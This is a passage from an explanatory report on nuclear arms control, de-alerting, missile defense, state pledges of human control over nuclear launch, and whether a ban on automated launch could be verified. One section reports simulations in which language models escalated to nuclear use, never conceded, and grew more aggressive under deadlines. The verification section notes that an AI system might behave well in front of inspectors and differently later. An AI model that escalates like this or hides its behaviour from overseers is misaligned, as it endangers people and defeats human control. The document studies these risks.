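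The flight time is also in dispute. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) quotes a 1983 KGB document that put it at four to six minutes for distant Soviet targets. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* still gives five to six minutes to Moscow. These figures are probably too low, since at Mach 8, about the speed usually given for the missile, 1,800 kilometers takes around 11 minutes. Even 11 minutes would hardly have reassured Soviet leaders. The CIA official thought that a warning of 8 to 10 minutes was essentially useless to them, and in Blair's timeline the American command system takes about 20 minutes to send a launch order.

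President Reagan had proposed that both sides give up such missiles entirely. The Soviet Union, which had 351 SS-20s, refused, and the first Pershing IIs arrived in late 1983. The Soviet position changed under Gorbachev, and in December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under inspection, including the last Pershing II in 1991.

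The INF Treaty removed both the fastest land-based threat to Soviet command posts and the SS-20s that posed the same kind of threat to Western Europe. It addressed the fear of decapitation more directly than any other agreement. But it did not cover submarine-launched missiles, which could still reach Moscow quickly from nearby seas, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter.

### Taking weapons off alert

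A government can also give itself more time by making its own weapons slower to launch. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, President Bush took all American strategic bombers off alert, along with 450 Minuteman II missiles that the United States planned to retire under START I. Gorbachev responded eight days later by taking Soviet heavy bombers and 503 land-based missiles off alert and ordering the bombers' weapons into storage.

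Both governments took these steps without a signed agreement or mutual inspections. Rothenberg had asked in 1967 whether one side's restraint would lead the other to follow or to exploit it. In 1991 the Soviet Union followed, but conditions were unusually favorable. Relations were good, START I had just settled the main limits, and the Minuteman IIs were already due to be retired.

Some measures also took longer to reverse than others. Technicians locked open a safety switch in each Minuteman II silo so that launch crews could no longer fire the missile from their control center. Maintenance workers had to visit every silo to reverse this, whereas a crew can undo detargeting in minutes or less.

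In 1997 Bruce Blair and two Princeton researchers, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel, proposed extending this "de-alerting" to most American and Russian missiles. Governments could disable the missiles with switches, remove parts that technicians would need hours to replace, or store the warheads separately. A false alarm could then no longer lead to a launch within minutes, even if a leader panicked or a computer malfunctioned. George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticized hair-trigger alert as candidates, but neither took the remaining silo-based missiles off alert as president.

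The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy argued against taking missiles off alert because, in a crisis, one side might attack before the other had finished putting its missiles back on alert. If each side had 100 ten-warhead missiles in silos, all off alert, the side that first got 20 ready could destroy all of the other side's missiles. Returning missiles to alert could also look like preparation for an attack, even if a government did it only out of caution.

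The danger is much smaller with single-warhead missiles, because a side would need 200 ready missiles to destroy 100, more than it has in this example. It is smaller still if both sides have submarines at sea, because the side that wins the race would still face retaliation. It is therefore safer to deal with the vulnerable missiles before de-alerting than to de-alert instead. START II could have made de-alerting safer in this way.

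It is also hard to find a way to delay launches that is both easy to verify and hard to exploit. The other side can't see from outside whether a safety switch is open. It could more easily check that warheads were in a distant storage site, but the site would be an obvious target.

Countries that take missiles off alert might race to put them back on in a severe crisis, but missiles on alert carry some risk of a mistaken launch every day. Nobody can measure either risk well enough to say which is larger for a given force. The case for keeping missiles on alert is weakest for the United States, whose submarines would let it retaliate even if it lost every silo.

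### The return of missile defense

When Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty, he said the country needed protection against terrorists and hostile states with a few long-range missiles. Russia called the treaty the cornerstone of strategic stability but reacted calmly to the withdrawal. Its defense minister said the American system had "only a virtual, not a real, existence", so there was nothing to retaliate against. The United States later installed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a large Russian attack.

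President Trump's current plan, Golden Dome, is much more ambitious. His January 2025 order called for defending the whole country against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, including those of major powers, with some of the interceptors in space. In May 2025 he said it would cost about $175 billion. The ABM Treaty would have prohibited both the nationwide defense and the interceptors in space.

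Supporters of missile defense can argue that even an imperfect shield would make a first strike harder to plan, and that a president who expected it to stop a small attack could wait to find out whether an alarm was real. This is a good argument for defending command posts and silos, as the ABM Treaty partly allowed. But defending a whole country also threatens the other side's ability to retaliate. Russian and Chinese planners have to consider whether the few missiles that survived an American first strike would get through, since interceptors work best against small numbers. They also have to plan decades ahead because new missile forces take so long to build. A national defense may therefore push a rival toward quicker launch or more weapons long before the defense works.

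Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, is meant to cross an ocean underwater, where no missile defense could stop it, and destroy a coastal city or port. When Putin presented it in March 2018 along with several other new weapons, he described them as a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. In October 2025 he announced that Russia had tested a Poseidon with its reactor running.

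Poseidon is poorly suited to a surprise attack on missiles because, at 100 kilometers an hour, it would need 60 hours to travel 6,000 kilometers. By Schelling's standard it is almost ideal, since it can punish an attacker but cannot disarm one. If Russian leaders trust it, they have less reason to launch their silo-based missiles on warning. But Russia already had missile submarines for retaliation, and it kept buying equipment for Perimeter's bunker until at least 2024, so Poseidon has not replaced Perimeter.

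Poseidon also raises Kahn's question about control again. It has no crew, and radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so it might be difficult to recall one during a journey of two or three days. Russia has not explained how it would do this. Two governments could end a war during the journey, but the weapon could still arrive unless they were able to stop it.

### Which limits remain

The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this, and for several years it promised not to deploy such missiles first. In 2024 it fired the Oreshnik, a missile with a range the treaty would have banned, at Ukraine, and in August 2025 it dropped the promise. Such missiles could again leave leaders in European capitals and Moscow with only a few minutes' warning.

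New START was the last treaty to expire, on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) explains. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty did not ban MIRVs, and it did not cover Poseidon, which is neither a missile nor a bomber. It also repeated the promise not to interfere with monitoring satellites. The 1974 treaty that limits the size of underground nuclear tests still contains that promise, but only for the means of checking compliance with its own terms.

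In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea, but Woolf (2026), in *Four options for arms control after New START*, found no sign of further talks. She also noted that Putin had not offered to resume exchanges of data, so the United States would have had less assurance that Russia was complying. This matters for launch decisions as well as arsenal size, because a government that does not know how many warheads its rival has added may assume that its own silos would not survive an attack.

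Soon after the treaty expired, the two governments agreed to begin new talks quickly and restore contacts between their militaries, Africanews reported. Yesina found in August that no arms control dialogue was taking place. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The United States wants China to take part, but China does not want to accept limits until Russia and the United States make large cuts. China has over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States each have more than 5,000.

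The November 2026 summit in Shenzhen did not resolve this. Reuters reported that Putin himself said the joint declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismissed its statement on nuclear war as a repetition of the one Reagan and Gorbachev made in 1985. But Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty two years later, so such a statement can come before a real agreement. Months before the summit, Woolf had proposed combining talks between leaders with expert groups working on smaller practical measures.

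No treaty now limits how many nuclear weapons the United States and Russia may have, how many warheads they may put on a missile or how many interceptors they may build. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty still bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and a 1971 treaty bans them on the seabed beyond coastal waters. Neither covers a torpedo that keeps moving, or Golden Dome's interceptors if they are not nuclear. The United States could return its bombers to alert or put more warheads on its Minuteman missiles without breaking any agreement, and Russia could do the same with its own forces.

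## What have states promised about human control of nuclear launch?

The treaties that limited missiles and missile defenses did not specify who, or what, may decide to launch. Since 2022, several governments have made promises about this. The governments all say that people must stay in charge, but their promises cover different acts, and none creates a legal duty between states.

| Date | Who made the promise | Key words | What the promise covers |
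|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | Britain, France and the United States | "human control and involvement" | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | The US government | a human "in the loop" | The same actions, for decisions to start or stop nuclear use |
| November 2024 | China and the United States | "human control over the decision" | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
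| December 2024 | The US Congress | "positive human actions" | Carrying out the president's decision |
| December 2025 | The UN General Assembly | "human control and oversight" | Whole nuclear command systems, with or without artificial intelligence (AI) |
| November 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the US treasury secretary | humans "involved" | Military decisions that use AI, nuclear or not |

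### The Western statements and American law

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. A few months earlier, Britain, France and the United States had made nearly the same promise in a joint paper for the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Britain also promised in its June 2022 defense AI strategy to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times.

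The word "informing" sets the strictest requirement in these texts. It covers the minutes before a decision, when officers and computers assess whether an attack is real. If a president ordered a launch because of a computer's assessment that nobody had checked, the United States would have broken its promise even though a human made the decision. Podvig worries most about automation at this stage.

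"Executing" covers the steps after the decision. Perimeter might not meet this requirement even with a crew in its bunker, because its command rockets bypass the missiles' own crews. But the texts apply only to "critical" actions, and each government decides for itself which actions those are.

In December 2024 Congress put a similar principle into the annual defense authorization act. It declared that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". This promise should last longer than one in a posture review, which a new president can replace without Congress. But it is only a statement of policy, with no ban or penalty. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced a bill that would have gone further by denying federal money for any nuclear launch by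 an autonomous system without "meaningful human control", but Congress did not pass it.

### What Biden and Xi agreed

In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, urged China and Russia to match the Western promise. China partly did so on 16 November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Peru and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

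This wording is narrower than the Western one because it leaves out informing and executing. A government could let computers judge whether an attack was real and carry out the launch, as long as a person decided in between. It also doesn't specify when the person has to decide. Lowther and McGiffin claimed that a president who chooses responses in advance has made the decision, even if an algorithm later picks the moment. A Russian leader who activated Perimeter in its automatic mode could claim the same.

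British practice shows why it would be hard to rule out every advance decision about nuclear launch. A submarine commander who opens a dead prime minister's letter is following instructions written before the war. The British government presumably counts this as human political control, and someone on board still has to judge whether the government has been destroyed.

The Biden–Xi statement mattered mainly because China agreed to it. China had not joined the more detailed Western promise and had generally been reluctant to discuss its nuclear forces with the United States. However, the two leaders signed nothing, and their statement did not set up talks on what human control would mean in practice.

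### The UN resolution of December 2025

The UN General Assembly first took up the subject in 2025. Its resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, warns that AI could shorten the time for decisions and produce false or misleading results, which might lead to an accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

1. The Assembly demands that humans control and oversee every nuclear command system, whether or not it uses AI.
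2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which systems that use AI remain under human control and do not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The policies should put this principle into practice, and states should voluntarily report on how they do so, as far as their security allows.
3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states could develop in UN disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums.
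4. It puts the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026.

The demand in the first paragraph is broader than any of the national promises. It covers the whole command system, not only a decision or critical actions, and it includes systems without AI, such as the original Perimeter. But "oversight" is vague, and a government could say that it oversees a machine it has switched on and can switch off.

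The Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations, although it wrote "demands". India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could also argue that the second paragraph's request to publish policies is not addressed to them, because "nuclear-weapon state" in the NPT means only China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States.

### Why did nuclear states vote against it?

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against it, but the UN's summary doesn't list the countries that abstained, so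 it is unclear whether any of the three supported it.

Britain, France and the United States voted against the resolution, although they say they already do what it calls for. It even cites the Anglo-French promise and the Biden–Xi affirmation.

The American delegation did explain its vote against a companion resolution on military AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the delegation feared "a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under centralized control. The same fear could explain the American vote on the nuclear text, which also asks UN bodies to develop common rules.

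It explains the British and French votes less well, because neither country opposed the companion resolution. They must have objected to something in the nuclear text itself. One likely reason is that it asks governments to report on how they keep humans in control, which could reveal details of their command systems. Another is that its opening line calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. Britain and France rely on nuclear deterrence and often resist texts that treat it as a temporary evil.

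Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed both resolutions. North Korea's vote is worrying because a small state that fears a strike that would kill its leaders may be especially tempted to automate nuclear retaliation.

The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, discussed the subject again in autumn 2026. On 19 October the Indian delegate, Manish Tewari, told it that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India used almost the same words as Biden and Xi, and like them did not mention warning systems or the steps after a decision. It is not clear whether the committee later adopted a successor to resolution 80/23.

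### Did the United States and China hold their AI dialogue?

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Xi said China and the United States should ensure that "the development of AI is always under human control", as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* reports. He was talking about AI in general and did not mention nuclear weapons. Trump opposed new limits on AI. After the summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI work to China.

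The two governments still agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the White House. China's Foreign Ministry added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That memorandum could matter more in a nuclear crisis than the AI channel, because the existing hotlines between the two countries have worked badly.

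The White House said that the next exchange in the AI dialogue would take place by November. There are conflicting accounts of how far this got:

- On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
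- The next day the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), presented the dialogue as already under way.
- On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due.

Whether the exchange happened on time depends on what counts as an exchange. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the White House to mean the November meeting between Trump and Xi. They met on 19 November, and both governments say the leaders discussed AI, so in this sense the exchange happened on time. It is much less certain that officials or technical experts held a separate session.

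The incident channel also lacked basic rules when the leaders met. According to an AFP preview in The Standard, *What issues do leaders face at the APEC summit?*, the two sides still had to agree on which incidents to report, who could report them and how quickly. Details like these make the older Russian-American notification agreements useful.

### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

On American television on 20 November, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying that no major military operation should be launched "without a human being involved".

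This goes further than the Biden–Xi affirmation in one respect, because it covers all major military operations, including nuclear launches. But a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. An officer who turns a key in response to a computer's instruction is involved, and an engineer who switched the computer on might be too.

The understanding also has no agreed text. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in none of the written statements released after the talks. The Chinese account was vaguer than Bessent's. According to the official news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That wording does not mention military operations, and it reads more like a proposal by Xi than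 an agreement.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that governments need to define which decisions must stay in human hands. Otherwise, he said, commanders under pressure in a war may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

### The three-way talks that left AI out

A broader agreement had seemed possible a week earlier. The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that China, Russia and the United States had spent several weeks negotiating an agenda for their leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. They aimed to agree on controlling the use of AI in the nuclear field, according to Kommersant's (2026) account of the report.

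RBC-Ukraine gives a fuller account of what the *Post*'s unnamed sources said. The war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons had largely dropped off the agenda because the three sides were looking for subjects they could agree on. Working groups discussed AI in critical weapons systems and a possible joint statement against nuclear war. The United States wanted stronger controls on all three arsenals, but China did not and offered to talk about nuclear transparency instead. One source thought AI in nuclear command was among the easiest subjects because no country would have to change its policy much.

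The leaders published their declaration on 19 November. Its four numbered points cover UN reform, petroleum products, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risk. In the fourth, the leaders repeat the 1985 Reagan–Gorbachev statement on nuclear war and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The full text, which Xinhua published, doesn't mention AI, human control or nuclear command.

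Only one of the two ideas that the working groups reportedly discussed reached the final text. None of the governments has explained why. The sources may have exaggerated how close the three sides were, or one government may have refused at the last moment. Trump and Xi may also have preferred to deal with AI between themselves. If so, they left out Russia, the country whose launch system raises the most questions.

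The statement on nuclear war was the easier choice because all three governments had already endorsed it. They did so with Britain and France in January 2022 (Arms Control Today, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026), the month before Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Still, the promised dialogue could take up AI later. China and the United States had not held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control since November 2023, and Washington had broken off its strategic stability talks with Moscow after the invasion. Arms Control Today noted that Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. The omission could be a sign of flexibility, or Xi may have left the condition out because the speech was short.

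### Russia's position

Russia has promised less than the other large nuclear powers. General Assembly resolution 80/23 cites existing promises of human control from China, the United States, France and Britain, but none from Russia, which voted against the resolution.

Russia's closest equivalent to a promise of human control is a sentence in its published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, which says that the president decides on the use of nuclear weapons. The sentence specifies who has the authority, but not how long before a launch he may decide or whether a machine may act on his decision after he is dead.

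Russia has kept Perimeter, which now has an automatic mode, according to Khalin. If Russian leaders planned to use only the mode with a crew, they could probably accept the Biden–Xi sentence without changing the system. They could even argue that the automatic mode complies, since a person has to activate it. A promise to keep humans involved in "executing" a decision would be harder to reconcile with either mode.

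Russia may also have a reason not to promise clearly that humans will always decide, because threats like Medvedev's reminder to Trump about the Dead Hand are more frightening if others suspect that the system is automatic. This is only a guess about Russian motives, but it fits the way the government talks openly about Perimeter without explaining how it works.

### Do the declarations matter?

Supporters think these declarations build a norm, a shared expectation that makes some actions harder to defend. There is some evidence for this. The idea spread from three Western allies to China and later to India. It also survived a change of American president, although Trump dislikes restrictions on AI and has abandoned many of Biden's policies. An American official who proposed an automatic launch mode today would have to justify going back on what two presidents have told China and on a policy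 that Congress wrote into law.

Skeptics can reply that no state had to give up anything to make these declarations, because none had said it wanted a computer to start a nuclear war. The *Post*'s source recommended the subject for this reason. The promises are also vague about details on which real systems differ, such as how warning data reach a leader and how long in advance the leader may decide. And the votes on resolution 80/23 suggest that several governments are willing to declare the principle but don't want others to ask how they apply it.

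A ban can be useful even if nobody plans to do what it forbids. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed them there. A government may find it easier to renounce a system before its armed forces have built it and come to depend on it. But the Outer Space Treaty is binding, and it covers objects that other countries can at least track, whereas the difference between a crewed bunker and an uncrewed one may be a single switch.

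The declarations do little to reassure a rival about existing systems, because a government that had secretly automated its retaliation would promise human control as readily as one that had not. The Soviet Union hid Perimeter for eight years after putting it on duty, and a promise made during that time would have given American planners almost no information.

Public promises of human control may have more effect inside the governments that make them. Officers and engineers who design a command system need to know what their leaders want, and a public promise gives them a reason to object to a design that removes the human. This only works if somebody turns the promise into instructions, so resolution 80/23's request for policies "operationalizing" human control is more useful than another general statement.

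The skeptics are right about the present, since there is no public evidence that any of these promises has changed how a nuclear force operates. The case for a norm depends on the future, and above all on whether Russia joins, because Russia owns Perimeter, the system that most needs such a rule. The three-way dialogue would be an obvious place to ask Russia to accept the sentence that China and the United States affirmed in 2024. A refusal would also be informative, because the sentence is worded so loosely that any government with a human crew in its command bunker should easily be able to accept it.

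## Could a ban on automated launch be defined and verified?

A binding ban would need more exact wording than the declarations, since any government suspected of violating it could dispute its terms. Its drafters would have to decide whether to regulate only the decision to launch, or also how an order reaches the missiles and what advice leaders get before they decide.

### What should the treaty forbid?

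The narrowest version, a decision ban, could require a person to order each launch after seeing the evidence meant to justify it. This timing would rule out a decision made in advance, such as arming Perimeter in a crisis.

A transmission ban would also require a separate crew to receive and act on a launch order before a missile can launch. The broadest version, an advice ban, would also prohibit using AI to assess whether an attack is real or to recommend a nuclear response.

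| | Decision ban only | With a transmission ban | With an advice ban as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter with a crew | Legal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Perimeter in automatic mode | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| American launch on warning | Legal | Legal | Legal only if AI does not assess the warning |
| AI that recommends a strike to a president | Legal | Legal | Illegal |

The decision ban asks for the least. It would outlaw only Perimeter's automatic mode, and no government has admitted to operating such a mode.

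The transmission ban would outlaw Perimeter, because its command rockets launch the silo missiles without their crews. It might also outlaw the American system that lets aircraft crews launch Minuteman missiles themselves, because it would be hard to write a rule that allowed the aircraft but not the rockets. Russia would probably lose more from the ban. It relies more on land-based missiles than the United States does, so losing Perimeter would make it more vulnerable to decapitation.

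The difficulty with an advice ban is defining AI. As its designers described it, Perimeter only checks sensors and communication links against fixed conditions, which does not require AI, so a treaty about AI alone would not cover the best-known automatic system. But if "AI" meant any program that processes warning data, the treaty would outlaw every modern early-warning system. Nuclear command has used automation for decades without giving machines autonomy, as War on the Rocks pointed out in 2022, and the treaty would have to distinguish automation from autonomy.

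Some supporters of human control oppose a broad ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Chris McGuire, a former US official, suggested in 2021 that the White House renounce AI for nuclear decisions. Yet in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* he calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong", because he expects AI to improve early warning and detection. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also describes uses for AI in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

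A better dividing line might be whether people can check the result. Speakers at a workshop reported on by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) were less worried about AI output that people could check without time pressure than about output meant to support a rapid decision. A treaty could allow AI to help plan maintenance or look for radar faults, but forbid using it as the only source for a warning that missiles are on their way.

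### When approval is not control

All three versions depend on what counts as a person's decision. A president who accepts a computer's recommendation to launch has formally approved it, but may have had no real chance to discover that the computer was wrong.

People tend to trust a machine's answer more than they should, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In the earlier crisis example, 9 of every 100 alarms are false. Suppose a computer recommends a launch after all 100, and the president approves 95 percent of its recommendations whether they are right or wrong. On average, between eight and nine of the nine wrong recommendations would lead to a launch. If the president has separate evidence and approves only 5 percent of the wrong recommendations, fewer than one would, on average. A treaty that requires only the president's approval would permit both arrangements.

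Missing information can have the same effect even on a skeptical president. A computer that summarizes the warning data leaves some of it out, and one that drafts the options may omit the best one. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran. A rule about who orders a launch would not have blocked that report.

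Requiring human oversight would still leave the problem of time. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2025) argues that the United States should write human oversight into law, but calls this insufficient, partly because AI can shorten the time for a decision. An officer with two minutes to decide may be able to do little more than agree with the system's recommendation.

A practical test of control is whether the person could have stopped the launch if the machine was wrong. To do that, the person needs evidence from a source other than the machine, time to examine it, and the authority to refuse. The system must also not launch if nobody answers. Soviet planners recognized this when they rejected a version of Perimeter that would launch unless somebody sent a stop order.

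A Perimeter crew that sees only a red light would satisfy the decision ban but fail the test. American launch on warning might narrowly pass for missiles from Russian silos, because radars can provide a second check before the president has to decide. There would be no time for that check if the missile came from a nearby submarine. A treaty that required real human control would therefore restrict launch on warning too, and the United States and Russia would probably both resist it for that reason.

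### Language models in simulated crises

Two studies from 2026 tested how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave when they have to make or recommend nuclear decisions.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulation in which three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total, in seven kinds of crisis. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side whose action it had changed.

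Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. This figure may be somewhat too high, because it counts every action above a certain level, and some of the higher levels are threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times accidents escalated lesser attacks or threats by GPT-5.2. No model made a concession, even when losing.

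GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most under deadlines. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with a fixed final turn. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios. They were also deadlines for winning the game, which is different from having seven minutes to judge a radar track.

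Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked for advice rather than staging a contest. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, then varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. For each answer, the model chose from a fixed list of options shown in random order.

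| Result for the escalation scenarios | Figure |
|---|---|
| Responses that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use | From 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) |
| Responses that chose nuclear use | Under 2 percent for every model |
| Threat or use when advising North Korea | 31 percent on average |
| Threat or use when advising the United States | 10 percent on average |
| Prompts on which all five answers agreed | 43 percent |
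| Prompts that got both nuclear and non-nuclear answers from the same model | 24 percent |

When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, three of the eight models chose nuclear options about 4 to 8 percentage points more often.

The two studies give very different impressions of how readily models use nuclear weapons. They used different models and ways of counting, but the difference in design probably matters too. Payne's models played to win over many turns against an opponent that also escalated, while Jensen and colleagues asked models for a single recommendation. If the rate depends this much on the setup, neither study can predict it for a real command system.

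Neither study tested how a model judges whether a warning is false, which is the hardest part of a launch decision, or whether a model's advice changes what a human leader does. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and they warn that a system with its own instructions and documents may behave differently from the basic models they tested. Payne says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The studies also provide no evidence about Perimeter, which does not need a language model.

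They do show that such advice can be unreliable. A president who asked one of these models the same question twice might be told to threaten a nuclear strike only the first time. This is a good reason to restrict AI advice about whether to launch, even though nobody knows how much that advice would influence the decision.

### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

Nuclear treaty inspectors have usually had something physical to count or measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, but their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, so inspectors could tell them apart with radiation detectors.

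No similar measurement can show whether a program will wait for a human order. Satellite photographs of a bunker do not show what its computers will do. Fujimoto and Benz note that researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but that the methods do not yet give results all experts would accept.

An older program with fixed rules would be easier to understand than a neural network, but a state could still change it within minutes of the inspectors leaving, whereas rebuilding a destroyed missile force takes years. Inspectors could compare the installed program with an approved copy, but they would need regular access to some of the most secret computers in the country. They would also have to be sure that no second computer was connected to the same missiles.

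Secrecy is a reasonable concern because the code might show how many explosions it takes to trigger the system, which sensors it relies on and how long it waits after losing contact. An enemy could use this to plan an attack that stayed just below the threshold for launch, or to set the system off with false signals.

### What inspectors could still check

A treaty could instead cover the people and equipment around the software.

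| Check | What it could show | How a state could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Published procedures | Who has to act before a launch | By using different procedures in secret |
| Staffing | Whether a crew is on duty | By giving the crew a switch that does nothing |
| Separate launch links | Whether someone has to connect the warning computers to the launch equipment by hand | By building a hidden connection |
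| Demonstrations | That the system can wait for a person | By switching to another mode afterward |
| Talks between specialists | What each side means by its terms | By sending people who do not know about the secret system |

Staffing checks can help expose a violation, since an empty command bunker would be strong evidence of automation. They are less useful for proving compliance, because the system may be able to launch without the crew that inspectors find there.

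Disconnecting launch links is more promising, because inspectors could check that a cable is missing or a switch is open. The United States did something similar in 1991, when technicians locked open a safety switch in each Minuteman II silo. But a connection that takes a long time to restore would delay a justified launch too, and a radio receiver is small enough to hide from inspectors.

Perimeter's command rockets may be the easiest part to verify. They carry no nuclear warheads, so radiation detectors might be able to distinguish them from armed missiles. Inspectors could then check a ban on command rockets much as they checked earlier limits on missiles. Such a ban would help enforce a transmission ban, although a state could still send automatic orders by other means. It would not help enforce a decision ban, because the rockets work the same way whether or not a crew makes the decision.

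Demonstrations would be least reliable for systems that use modern AI. A model that gives different answers to the same question could behave well in front of visitors and badly the next day. GPT-5.2's behavior in Payne's games suggests that a system may also look restrained in a test without a deadline and become aggressive when it faces one. Visitors would need to see many runs under many conditions, which would reveal more about the system than its owner would want them to know.

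American and Chinese specialists from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have met since 2019. According to Brookings (2025), they found early on that they had no shared definitions of key AI terms, which made it hard to understand each other's positions. Each side then wrote its own glossary so that they could compare meanings. Their points of agreement included human control of nuclear launch, which Biden and Xi later endorsed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) has urged Trump to move official talks on AI in nuclear operations to this working level.

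### Would a state cheat?

A state that hides an automatic retaliation system gives up the system's deterrent effect. In the earlier example, a publicly known automatic system raised the total risk of nuclear war in a crisis from 0.002 to 0.003. A hidden system would add the same risk of a false launch without preventing any attacks, so the total would be 0.004, twice the risk without automation.

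A government might still want a hidden system as insurance. Its leaders may care about retaliation for its own sake, or may distrust the officers who would have to carry it out. A backup may also help them wait during an alarm, as Yarynich said of Perimeter. If it kept them from launching on warning, it could even reduce the total risk. A government could also keep the system secret in peacetime and reveal it in a crisis, when it most wanted to frighten the enemy. The enemy would then have little time to decide whether the claim was true.

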